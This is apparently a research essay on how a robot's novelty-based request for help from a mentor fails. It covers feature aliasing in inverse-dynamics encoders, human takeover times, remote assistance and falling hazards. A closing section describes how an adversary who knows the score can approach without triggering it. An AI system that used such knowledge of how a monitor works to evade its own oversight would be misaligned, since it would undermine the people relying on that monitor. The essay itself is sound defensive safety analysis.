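For a million steps and two features, ε is 0.01. Designers also have a theoretical reason to want few features. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on the number of requests grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). For a million steps, that is 100,000 with two features and about 810,000 with 32, a size that worked well for NGU. An encoder that discards everything the agent cannot control would look attractive for this reason.

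The safety guarantee rests on local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. The assumption is that some finite number L exists such that, for all pairs of states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

The left side is the change in safety when the agent is in s but follows the advice for s′.

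Let s′ be the empty road and s the same road with a car, and measure the distance between their features. The mentor advises "go" in s′ and "wait" in s. Suppose that with the car present, waiting avoids a catastrophe with probability 0.999 and going does so with probability 0.6. The left side of the inequality is then 0.999 − 0.6 = 0.399. The features are identical, so the distance is zero, the right side is L × 0 = 0, and no finite L satisfies the inequality. Any difference in safety between the two actions produces the same contradiction.

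If the features are treated as the state, s and s′ are one state and the inequality holds trivially. But this violates the theory's assumptions that the agent observes the state completely and that the mentor has one fixed answer for each state. A mentor who looks at the actual road will say "go" at one moment and "wait" at the next, although the features have not changed.

Plaut and colleagues bound the total extra risk by L × ε × R, where R limits how often the default algorithm's choices differ from the mentor's. Without a finite L, the theorem no longer rules out a collision, although the robot might still avoid one if its default algorithm happens to wait. Plaut and colleagues add that without local generalization, no algorithm can guarantee avoiding catastrophe in general, even if the mentor's behaviour is easy to learn.

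If the features contain even a faint trace of the car, the robot will in principle ask about it once the plan is long enough. If the two roads have features 0.005 apart, the inequality holds with L of about 80. With ε at 0.01, the robot still does not ask, and L × ε is 0.8 for each mistake, more than the 0.399 at stake, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. But ε shrinks as T grows. With two features, it falls below 0.005 once the plan covers more than 8 million steps, and the robot then asks about the car. If the distance is exactly zero, the robot never asks about the car, however long the plan is.

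Because the robot compares its planned action with past advice, it can end up asking for help only when it was about to do the safe thing. Suppose a car is approaching and the mentor has only ever advised "go" at this kerb. If the default algorithm proposes going, the robot goes without asking, as in the traffic-light example. If it proposes waiting, the robot asks, because it finds no similar case in which the mentor advised waiting. Once the mentor has answered "wait", the memory holds both pieces of advice for the same features, so neither proposal will look unfamiliar there again. Contradictory advice for identical features would be good evidence of aliasing, but the algorithm does not check for it.

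The algorithm also asks the mentor at random, on about one step in ten in the example with a million steps and two features. Some of these requests will happen as a car approaches, but they do not protect the robot at that moment, because on a step that seems familiar it carries out its own proposal and uses the mentor's answer only to improve later proposals. If those later proposals depend on the same features, the default algorithm cannot learn to go on one road and wait on the other.

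Plaut and colleagues compare their need for exact distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

### Networks that preserve distances

A related failure in image classifiers is called feature collapse. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes it as a network mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same region as familiar ones and then making overconfident predictions about them. For example, training a classifier to tell cats from dogs does not reward it for keeping the features of a lorry separate from those of a cat, just as training did not reward the network for keeping the difference in the case of the car.

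The usual remedy is to require that the network roughly preserve distances. For any two inputs x and x′, the distance between their features must lie between two multiples of the distance between the inputs:

a × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ b × distance(x, x′), with a greater than zero.

The lower limit prevents collapse because it requires different inputs to have different features. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features. Mathematicians call a map that satisfies both limits bi-Lipschitz.

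In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) present SNGP, a classifier designed to detect when an input is far from its training data. They argue that a model guarding against the worst case must distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so that it can use its own prediction for the former and treat all answers as equally likely for the latter. SNGP adds spectral normalization to an ordinary network, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. It also replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose confidence falls as an input gets farther from the training examples. On a small test problem, the network remained confident about points far from its data with either change alone, but not with both.

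Spectral normalization prevents collapse in residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the correction can stretch distances by at most a factor α, and α is below 1, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs. Inputs at distance d leave the layer at a distance between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced SNGP, gives α below 1 as a sufficient condition. The guarantee can be weak, since ten layers with α at 0.5 could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

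Adding such a network after the inverse-dynamics encoder cannot repair the delivery robot's score, because SNGP preserves distances between its own inputs, which here are the encoder's features. The empty road and the road with the car have identical features, so the distance between them is zero, and b × 0 is still zero. The Gaussian process therefore assigns the same confidence to both.

The constraint could help if the designer applied it to the encoder itself, starting from the image. The encoder would then have to keep some trace of the car, even if the inverse-dynamics loss did not reward it. This conflicts with keeping the list of features short, because a network cannot compress every possible image into a few dozen numbers and still preserve all the distances between images. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) warns that adding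 a step to reduce a classifier's features to 25 numbers raises the risk of collapse, and leaves that step out.

The designer would also have to decide which distance to preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the constraint refers to a fixed measure of distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for complex data such as images. The Euclidean distance between pixel values would work badly for the robot. In a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, a distant car might cover 36 pixels and change each by half the brightness range, giving a distance of 3. A passing cloud that dims every pixel by 5 per cent of the range gives a distance of 3.2. An encoder that preserved these distances would register the car but give slightly more weight to the cloud.

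## How late the request comes when a vehicle approaches

A delivery robot most needs to notice city traffic, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues chose as their example of change that a novelty score should ignore. They first test the idea in a maze whose walls change to random colours at every step. The agent can safely ignore the colours because they can't hurt it. A car can hurt the robot, so the robot's score has to rise early when one is coming.

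### The time budget

The mentor has to notice a request, look at the scene and answer, and the robot then has to act on the answer. Let T be the time left before the collision, R the mentor's response time and E the time the robot needs to get clear. A request can prevent the collision only if

T > R + E.

The last useful moment to ask is when T equals R + E. Engineers use a similar sum for cars that hand control back to a human driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, divides the driver's time budget into a takeover time and a buffer. The takeover time corresponds to R. The buffer corresponds to E, because it gives the driver time to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre.

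Suppose the robot is crossing a one-way street 3 metres wide. Broken cobbles have slowed it to 4 centimetres a second, and it is near the middle when a car comes into view 90 metres away. The car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) and neither brakes nor swerves, so it will reach the robot in 6 seconds. The mentor needs 3 seconds to answer, and the robot, at its full speed of 1 metre a second, needs about 1.5 seconds to reach a kerb. The robot must therefore ask by the time the car is 4.5 seconds, or 67.5 metres, away, which is 1.5 seconds after the car appears.

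The robot's two features are still its distance from the kerb (1 now means the far kerb) and the slope of the ground. The mentor once advised it in the middle of this street when no car was coming, so its memory contains the pair (0.50, 0.10). The asking threshold is still 0.30.

| Time to contact | Car's distance | Features | Novelty score | Would asking still help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 s | 90 m | (0.46, 0.10) | 0.04 | Yes, with 1.5 s to spare |
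| 4.5 s | 67.5 m | (0.48, 0.10) | 0.02 | Only just |
| 3.0 s | 45 m | (0.50, 0.10) | 0.00 | No, the answer arrives at contact |
| 1.5 s | 22.5 m | (0.52, 0.10) | 0.02 | No |
| 0 s | 0 m | (0.90, 1.00) | 0.98 | No |

The novelty score changes slightly as the robot moves slowly past the spot it remembers, and it happens to be lowest when the car is 45 metres away. The impact then throws the robot towards the far kerb and tips it on its side. Its features are now unlike anything in memory, so it asks for help, but 4.5 seconds too late. The request may still be worth sending, because the robot needs someone to pick it up.

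Even a mentor who answered instantly could not prevent this collision, because the robot would still need a second and a half to leave the street. The mentor's speed matters only if the score rises before contact.

### How quickly people take over

The 3 seconds were an assumption. The closest large set of measurements comes from experiments in which a self-driving car signals a person to take the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

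People take longer to respond when they have more time. In an earlier review summarized by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when the experiment allowed them 3 seconds, and 2.69 when it allowed them 6. The robot's car also leaves 6 seconds, so the assumed response time of 3 seconds is reasonable for an alert person. In their own analysis, Zhang and colleagues found a mean of 2.25 seconds when urgency was high and 3.95 when it was low. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 3.61 seconds.

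Drivers may take over faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded. The averages for individual manufacturers range from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

It is unclear how well these figures apply to a mentor. A driver is already in the car, and the measured time usually ends at the first deliberate movement, such as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees. That movement may be the wrong one, and Liang and colleagues report that tight time budgets produce quick but poor takeovers. A mentor has to choose an action before answering. But a mentor who was already watching the camera could be faster than a driver who was reading.

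Some responses also take much longer than the average. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. The robot needs a response within 4.5 seconds, even if it asks as soon as the car appears. A mentor with the same response times as these drivers would meet that limit on average but miss it in a large share of cases.

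The time to get clear could also be longer than 1.5 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that the time budgets researchers recommend exceed the takeover times in the same experiments by an average buffer of 6 seconds. In one experiment with buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, drivers needed at least 4 to keep the collision rate acceptable. The robot only has to move a metre and a half, so it should need less. If it did need 4 seconds, its budget would be 7 seconds, and the car would have been too close from the moment it appeared.

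### What the rule for self-driving cars requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane, at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over. The signal must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop itself, but it may not begin stopping until at least 10 seconds after the demand began, except after a severe failure.

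For foreseeable events, such as its motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 15 metres a second, the car travels 150 metres during the 10-second wait. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 28 metres. The car must issue the demand about 178 metres before the exit, almost twice the distance at which the oncoming car first comes into the robot's view.

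The following table applies these response times to the robot's time budget. The regulation's 10 seconds is the minimum wait before the car may begin to stop, so it reflects how much time regulators wanted to give a driver, not how long drivers take to respond.

| Source of the response time | Response time | Last useful moment to ask | Car's distance then | Margin if the robot asks at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
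| Fastest average in the experiments | 0.69 s | 2.2 s before contact | 33 m | 3.8 s |
| Manufacturers' records from real cars | 1.14 s | 2.6 s | 40 m | 3.4 s |
| Mean of all 520 averages | 2.72 s | 4.2 s | 63 m | 1.8 s |
| Drivers holding a device | 3.61 s | 5.1 s | 77 m | 0.9 s |
| Shortest wait under the UN rule | 10 s | 11.5 s | 173 m | 5.5 s too late |
| Slowest average in the experiments | 19.79 s | 21.3 s | 319 m | 15.3 s too late |

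With the fastest mentor, a score that responds to the car would need to rise by the time the car is 33 metres away. With the slowest, the robot would need to detect cars more than 300 metres away, which few city streets would allow. A score that rises only at contact is too late in every row, by 2.2 seconds with the fastest mentor and 21.3 seconds with the slowest.

The regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could no longer avoid it. For a car travelling at 15 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, that point comes 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds, before impact. When an unexpected event such as roadworks or missing lane markings requires the driver to take over, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The car must also recognise every situation in which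 it needs to hand over control. A car that relied on the delivery robot's score could not meet this requirement if any of those situations involved another vehicle.

### Asking a remote assistant

Robotaxis and driverless trucks already have something like a mentor in the remote-centre staff they can ask for advice. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long their staff take to respond. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives no figure for Aurora's trucks, but writes that a truck's safety should not depend on an answer and that if none comes, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, in its reply to the same inquiry, puts the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant needs to review the scene and respond.

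None of the replies gives an exact total, so we can't tell from them whether a remote assistant could help the robot. "A matter of seconds" could mean 2 seconds, which would leave time to spare, or 8, which would be too long. The companies were more precise about signal delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at one company. A car at 15 metres a second covers 7.5 metres in half a second, so even the worst delay takes up only a small part of the robot's 90 metres. But the delay makes the car look farther away to the assistant than it really is. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

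Staffing could add to the wait. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Few vehicles need help at any one time, but several might request it at once when an accident blocks a junction. Waymo also reports that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers. This suggests that answers often come too slowly to matter in changing traffic, though the delay is harmless when the vehicle only needs to know whether to pass a parked van.

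The companies say they do not use remote advice to avoid collisions. Waymo writes that its vehicles do their own braking and evasive steering, and Zoox writes that its staff need not respond in real time to prevent a crash. Motional's vehicles usually stop, or slow to a crawl, before they request help. In 2022 about 90 per cent of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but that share has since fallen to about 6 per cent as the vehicles learned to get round them. Stopping works well for such obstacles because a fallen branch will still be there when the answer arrives, but if the robot in the street stops to wait for the mentor, it stays in the car's path.

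A request has to fit within the time budget to be useful, but the answer can still be wrong. Markey's office describes a case in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

These vehicles would therefore not run into oncoming traffic just because a novelty score failed to rise, as long as their own collision avoidance worked. The danger is greatest for an agent that relies mainly on the mentor for protection, like the one in the theory of Plaut and colleagues. Their algorithm receives the mentor's advice and acts on it within a single step, so the theory does not include response time. With a real mentor, a step would have to last at least 3 seconds, during which the car travels 45 metres.

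### Changing the example

A robot that has been hit during training might do better, but only slightly. As the road model showed, training on collisions pushes the encoder to record whether a car is close enough to strike during the next step, but not to record the car any earlier. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second would therefore get about a tenth of a second of warning, when it needs 4.5 seconds.

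An earlier crash can prevent even the late request. Suppose the mentor advised the robot to lie still until someone came after that crash. The memory then contains the features of a robot on its side near the far kerb. If a second crash leaves it in much the same position, the score stays near zero and the robot doesn't ask.

Next, suppose that the robot has an automatic brake with its own distance sensor, that it is crossing at a normal walking pace, and that its features include its speed. The features still contain nothing about the car, but the speed feature drops when the brake engages. If the mentor has only ever advised the robot here while it was moving, that drop may push the score over the threshold, and the request then comes when the robot brakes. If the brake engages when the car is 75 metres away, the request comes 5 seconds before contact, with half a second to spare. If it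 engages at 22.5 metres, the request comes 3 seconds too late.

This is a fragile way to detect a car, because robots stop for many reasons, and once the mentor has advised on a few stops in this street, stopping there is no longer novel. The designer could get the same warning by having the distance sensor trigger the request directly. Automatic braking might also improve the encoder, but with the same limits as training data from a careful driver.

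If the robot stands still, its features are constant, so its score doesn't show even the small changes in the table, however many cars go by. This is dangerous in the middle of the street, where the time budget is the same as before. On the kerb the robot has no deadline, because the car will pass in front of it, and it could wait 20 seconds for the slowest mentor in the experiments. So the kerb is the best place to ask, but a robot that already has the mentor's advice to cross from there will set off without asking.

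### A late signal and an absent one

The robot's score would also fail if it responded to cars but rose too slowly. Suppose the encoder had kept a trace of the car that added 9/h to the score, where h is the car's distance in metres, and the robot's own small movements added nothing. The score would be 0.10 with the car at 90 metres and would reach the threshold of 0.30 at 30 metres, 2 seconds before contact. The request would come 2.5 seconds too late for a mentor who needs 3 seconds.

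Lowering the threshold to 0.13 solves this problem. The robot then sends the request when the car is 69 metres away, 4.6 seconds before contact, which is just in time. But a lower threshold also causes more false alarms. On a street 3 metres wide, the robot can move 90 centimetres either way from the remembered spot without asking when the threshold is 0.30, but only 39 centimetres when it is 0.13, so it would often ask about an empty street. Drivers may also take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, as Liang and colleagues note. A faster mentor or a camera that picked up the car from farther away would also help.

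None of this helps when the features contain no information about the car. Lowering the threshold then produces more requests, but they are unrelated to traffic. In the first table, the robot's score is 0.04 when the car is 90 metres away, so with a threshold of 0.03 it would ask there. That score comes entirely from the robot's position, so the robot would ask at the same spot on an empty street. The request would wrongly count as a success in a test that included only crossings with cars.

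Requests unrelated to traffic will sometimes come in time by luck. Suppose the robot asks at random on 1 per cent of its steps, which at ten steps a second means about one request every ten seconds. Fifteen steps pass between the car's appearance and the last useful moment to ask, so the chance of at least one request in that time is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 per cent. The mentor would have to answer about 360 requests an hour, and the robot would still fail to ask in time for about six cars out of seven.

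A designer can tell the two failures apart by keeping the robot at the same spot and comparing its scores with no car and with a car at several distances. If the scores differ consistently when the car is 90 metres away, even slightly, a lower threshold or a more sensitive formula may make the request come earlier. If they are identical until contact, the designer has to change the features.

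## A falling object

The dot that Ivashkov and colleagues' encoder ignored moved at random, so their experiment doesn't show whether the encoder would also ignore a hazard that moves predictably. Falling objects are very predictable, and Rakelly and colleagues followed their traffic-light proof with an experiment on one, using trained networks and images.

### A game of catching fruit

The experiment uses Catcher, a simple video game in which the player slides a paddle left and right to catch a piece of fruit falling from the top of the screen. Catching the fruit earns a positive reward, missing it earns a negative one, and the game ends after one piece. The player cannot change the fruit's path.

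Rakelly and colleagues first trained encoders without any rewards, using 50,000 steps of play in which the paddle moved at random. Each encoder turned a 64-by-64-pixel image into 256 features. One learned through an inverse-dynamics model. Another used a forward objective, which favours features that, together with the action, reveal as much as possible about the next features. A third used a "state-only" objective, which is the same but leaves out the action. They then froze each encoder and trained a new player that received only its features.

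The player with inverse-dynamics features learned more slowly than the one with forward features and levelled off at a lower return. To see what information the inverse-dynamics features lacked, Rakelly and colleagues trained another network to predict the positions of the paddle and the fruit from the features. They also repeated the test with ten randomly coloured circles in the background, redrawn at every step.

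| Objective | Background | Error for the paddle | Error for the fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Plain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Inverse dynamics | Plain | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Forward | Circles | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Inverse dynamics | Circles | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Features from inverse-dynamics training retained information about the paddle almost as well as those from forward training, but their error for the fruit was more than three times as large. The paper gives no error figure for guessing, so the features may still have contained some information about the fruit. The results were similar when the circles bounced smoothly around the screen.

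The forward features located the fruit accurately, so the information was in the images. The inverse-dynamics features left the fruit out even though it fell steadily. This result is better evidence about an approaching hazard than the random dot, although the information bottleneck in this experiment also pushed the encoder to discard unneeded information.

A variation of the game shows the opposite omission. The paddle has a gripper, which must be open to catch the fruit. The state-only features recorded the fruit well, with an error of 0.10, but a network using them to predict whether the gripper was open did about as well as chance. One action sets the gripper, so its current position doesn't help predict its next one, and an objective that ignores actions doesn't favor features that record it.

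Leaving out the encoder does not easily solve the problem. Rakelly reports that a player that learned directly from the images made no progress when the circles were in the background.

In another check, Rakelly and colleagues trained networks to predict the near-optimal value of each action from the frozen features. The average error was roughly the same for good and bad features, yet the players with bad features played worse. Rakelly and colleagues suspect that small errors in a few states were enough to change what the player did. A hazard is also present in only a few states, so a low average error in a test of an encoder is weak evidence that its features capture the hazard.

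### If the fruit were a rock

Suppose the designers turned the fruit into a rock and reversed the rewards, so that the player had to dodge it. Apart from the change of picture, the encoder would be the same, because it finished training before any reward was used. It would still be trained to account for random movements, and it still wouldn't need the falling object to do so. The rewards matter only in the second stage, and by then the object's position is already hard to recover.

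The curious Atari agents chose their actions from the pixels, so they could dodge an enemy that was missing from their features. The Catcher player has only the features, so a robot built like it would have trouble both asking about the rock and dodging it.

The experiment did not include a mentor or a novelty score. Unlike in a real accident, the fruit did not push the paddle when it landed. If a falling rock did push the paddle, the encoder could learn to record the rock just before impact but, as with the car, not while it was still high up.

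### A box in the hand and a box on the shelf

Now give the delivery robot an arm and put it to work in a warehouse. Let z be the height of its hand and b the height of the box it is holding, both in metres above the robot's base, and let a be the distance the hand moves up or down in one step. While the robot holds the box,

z′ = z + a and b′ = b + a.

Either difference reveals the action, so the box, unlike the car, is a useful clue, though a redundant one. An encoder under a tight bottleneck could keep only z, because the box's height can be calculated from z while the robot holds the box. Whether the hand is holding anything may be worth recording separately, because a heavy box can make the arm rise less for the same command.

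Ivashkov and colleagues tested features of this kind on a simulated arm that moves a cube around a table. A linear formula recovered the cube's position from the frozen features with an R² of 0.998, and the gripper's with 0.999. Controllability may not fully explain this accuracy, since a competing method that does not predict actions reached 0.975 for the cube.

The robot can't control a box that slips off a shelf above it, so the encoder can discard information about the box, as with the fruit and the car.

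The box that the robot itself drops is a harder case. Once it leaves the hand, no action affects its fall, and on those steps the dropped box gives no more information than the box from the shelf. But a trained encoder is the same fixed function of the image whether or not the robot still controls the box. If it learned to locate the box by its appearance, it will probably continue to do so during the fall. If it learned to infer the box's height from the hand's position, the features will represent the box as still in the hand. No published experiment seems to have tested which happens.

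In the favourable case, the two features are z and b, and the encoder tracks both correctly. The mentor has advised the robot while it held the box at every height up to 1.2 metres, so z and b are equal in every stored pair. The robot then drops the box from 1.2 metres and keeps its hand still. When the box has fallen a distance d, the nearest stored pair is d/√2 away. With the asking threshold at 0.30, the robot asks once the box has fallen 42 centimetres, which takes 0.29 seconds. The box hits the robot's base 0.20 seconds later.

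The score correctly rose before contact because a box well below the hand is unlike anything in memory, but too little time was left for a person to respond.

An encoder that locates boxes by their appearance might even respond to a similar box falling from the shelf. A designer could not rely on this, because the encoder would not respond the same way to a falling lamp or roof tile, which does not resemble anything the robot handles.

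### How long a fall takes

Without air resistance, an object dropped from height h takes

t = √(2h/g)

to land, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the robot needs half a second to move out from under it. The table shows how much of the fall that leaves for the mentor, if the robot asks at the very moment the object starts to fall. The last column applies to the mentor of the road example, who needs 3 seconds to answer.

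| Height above the robot | Time to land | Time left for the mentor | How long before the fall a 3-second mentor needs the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.64 s | 0.14 s | 2.9 s |
| 5 m | 1.01 s | 0.51 s | 2.5 s |
| 10 m | 1.43 s | 0.93 s | 2.1 s |
| 20 m | 2.02 s | 1.52 s | 1.5 s |
| 60 m | 3.50 s | 3.00 s | 0 s |

The fastest average response time in the driving experiments, 0.69 seconds, would be too slow for an object that falls 5 metres. The overall mean of 2.72 seconds would be too slow for one that falls 20 metres. The mentor who takes 3 seconds to respond can help only if the object falls from at least 60 metres, about the height of a 20-storey building, and the robot notices it at once.

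A late score is a bigger problem here than on the road, because a falling object speeds up. It has used 71 per cent of its time when it is halfway down, compared with 50 per cent for a car that has covered half its distance at a steady speed. If the robot's score rose only when the object was halfway down a 20-metre fall, 0.59 seconds would remain before impact.

### Machines that dodge

Robots can react much faster than this. *Threat-Aware UAV Dodging of Human-Thrown Projectiles with an RGB-D Camera* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that uses a camera measuring both colour and depth to dodge objects people throw at it. Its software takes an average of 26.4 milliseconds to go from detecting the thrower's pose to predicting the object's path. An earlier system that looks for the ball itself took 320 milliseconds on the same type of processor.

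The drone gains more time by watching the thrower's arm. In one simulated replay of a real throw, it predicted a possible collision 0.14 seconds before the ball left the hand. The earlier system detected the ball 0.09 seconds after release, and the ball hit its drone a quarter of a second later. In 30 such trials, the new drone avoided 97 per cent of the throws and the old one avoided 60 per cent. In real tests, the new drone hovered 6 metres from the thrower and avoided 76 per cent of the balls. The balls averaged 13.3 metres a second, a speed that covers 6 metres in about 0.45 seconds.

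*Fully Autonomous Neuromorphic Navigation and Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* reports an overall delay of only 2.3 milliseconds on a drone that avoids obstacles moving at up to 10 metres a second. The drone uses an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. It avoids objects without identifying them or calculating their paths. The system is built to respond to things that move by themselves, which makes it almost the reverse of an inverse-dynamics encoder.

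For heavier robots, the body can take up most of the available time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Dodgeball*, train a two-legged robot with a measure of threat based on the acceleration it would need to escape. If a part of the body must move a distance δ within τ seconds, the required acceleration is 2δ/τ², and the threat is

S = 1 − exp[−(required acceleration / 2)²],

with acceleration in metres per second squared. A part that must move half a metre has a threat of 0.22 with one second left and 0.98 with half a second left. The measure rises well before contact because it uses the ball's position and speed. During training it shapes the rewards. On the real robot, a motion-capture system supplies the ball's position directly, so the robot doesn't depend on an encoder to keep it.

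*Learning Agile Humanoid Dodgeball with Onboard Monocular Vision* (2026) replaces that external system with a single camera on the robot. In simulation, success fell as the ball's flight became shorter, because less time made both seeing and moving harder. The hardest throws left about 0.25 seconds, and the robot failed to recognize these as threats most often.

### A faster mentor

The mentor can be a computer. *Supercomputing for High-speed Avoidance and Reactive Planning in Robots* (Lachmansingh, González-Estrada and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that dodged foam darts using plans from a remote computer. A dart took about 450 milliseconds to arrive. A person needs 180 to 200 milliseconds to react to a simple visual signal, before making any choice. A computer on the same campus returned a plan in 22.9 milliseconds on average, and one 300 kilometres away in 30.0. The arm avoided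 84 per cent of the darts with the nearby computer and 88 per cent with the distant one, so the extra distance did not visibly reduce its performance. Some hits occurred because the arm's motors were too slow.

The experiment shows that a remote computer can respond in time, but it skipped the step at which the delivery robot fails, which is detecting the hazard. The toy gun sent a signal when it fired, and motion-capture cameras tracked where it was pointing, so the arm did not have to detect anything. The delivery robot never sends a request to the remote computer, so a 30-millisecond response would not help it. Lachmansingh and colleagues also recommend keeping basic reflexes on the robot and using the remote computer for heavier planning.

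The robot in *REBot* (2025) plans a way around slow obstacles and uses a reflex for fast ones, such as thrown balls and kicks. A warehouse robot could likewise use a reflex for fast hazards and ask its mentor only about those that leave enough time for an answer. The reflex would need information beyond the controllable features used by the novelty score, or it would miss the falling box too.

Even a perfect reflex can be too late to prevent an accident. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) includes a task in which a cube starts near the edge of a table, sliding outwards, and the robot arm cannot reach round in front of it. A safety model reliably predicted that the cube would fall, but at one of the harder settings the failure rate was 0.95 whether the arm had no safety system, a learned one or one with perfect knowledge. A perfect reflex may also be too late for the robot that drops a box onto its own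 base, if it can't move the base within half a second.

### Asking before anything falls

For most falls, then, the robot would have to ask before the object starts to move. An early sign of danger, like the thrower's arm, could prompt it to ask. A box, for example, may lean over the edge of a shelf for a while before it slips. But the robot doesn't control the leaning box either, so the encoder should be no more likely to record the lean than the fall.

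The robot's own location is a better trigger. The robot's actions change its location, so the features should include it. A novelty score can then rise when the robot first reaches an aisle between tall shelves. The robot can stop at the entrance and wait, which gives even a slow mentor time to answer.

The mentor's answer then matters a great deal, because the robot will reuse it. Suppose the mentor finds the shelves stable and says "go through". The next day, with a box about to slip, the robot follows the same advice without asking, just as in the traffic-light example. If the mentor instead says "take the other route", the advice is safe whether or not a box is loose. If the mentor would say this on both days, the advice also satisfies local generalization despite the aliasing, because following one day's advice on the other adds no risk. However, the robot then makes a longer trip every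 time, even on days when nothing falls.

A mentor who doesn't know that the features leave out the boxes has no reason to choose the longer route. The designer could instead make the robot ask the mentor on every visit to such an aisle, even a familiar one. That would take more of the mentor's time, and a box could still slip after the mentor said "go through".

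## An unfamiliar adversary

A car or a falling box follows the same course whatever the robot does, at least until it hits the robot. An opponent watches the robot and adjusts, so the robot's actions affect part of what the opponent does. Features based on what the robot can control leave out the car, but they may include the opponent, depending on how the opponent reacts.

### What a thief's reactions reveal

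Suppose a thief on the pavement wants the delivery robot's groceries. As in the example of the careful driver, the robot can stay or go, and its wheels slip on one in five attempts to go. This time it chooses each action equally often, without regard to the thief. The table gives the lowest average loss an inverse-dynamics model could reach with different features, for three ways the thief might behave during training.

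| Thief's behaviour | Thief only | Robot's position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Steps back when the robot moves | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Steps back when the motor sounds, even if the wheels slip | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |

A thief who leans on a wall and ignores the robot until it comes within reach poses the same problem as the car. Adding the thief to the features doesn't help, even if the thief is visible the whole time.

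If a thief steps back when the robot moves, that reaction is a good clue to the robot's action, but the robot's own position is an equally good one. Training could produce features that track either or both, and they might track the thief only because a person fills more of the picture. The thief's reaction adds information about the action that the robot's position lacks only if the thief responds to the motor rather than to the movement. Even then, the encoder needs to record only whether the thief stepped back, and can leave out how close the thief is and whether the thief has a hand on the bag.

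Real people also take time to react, so a robot that acts ten times a second will have taken another action before a person can respond to the last one. When a model compares one observation with the next, the thief's reaction between them is to an earlier action. That reaction helps the model infer the robot's latest action only if the robot tends to repeat itself.

The loss covers only behaviour that occurred during training, so it doesn't determine what the features do when a thief reacts in a new way. Suppose the encoder learned to judge the thief's distance by the thief's height in the picture, and every thief in training stood upright. A thief who crouches to half their standing height will seem twice as far away, and the features will match those of a thief backing off. Another unfamiliar posture might produce features unlike any in memory, and the robot would ask for help. A designer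 can't know in advance which will happen.

Burda and colleagues trained curious agents on two-player Pong, but one network controlled both paddles, so the experiment did not test an independent opponent. Each action was a pair of moves, one for each paddle. An inverse-dynamics encoder in that set-up would have to represent both paddles to infer both moves. A designer with records of opponents' actions could similarly train the encoder to infer those actions as well as the robot's.

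### An opponent that knows the score

Suppose the thief knows that the novelty score depends only on the robot's position and movements. The thief can then approach from any side, at any speed and with any tool. As long as the thief doesn't touch the robot, block it or make it brake, the robot keeps driving through familiar positions and its score stays below the asking threshold. The thief doesn't need to know the threshold or the stored features.

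An opponent can be harder to detect than a car because the opponent can look for an approach that leaves no trace in the features. Nobody steers a car to evade the novelty score, so if cars happen to leave a trace, it will be there next time. Testing the score against opponents who weren't trying to stay unnoticed would overstate how well it detects those who are.

### Winning by falling over

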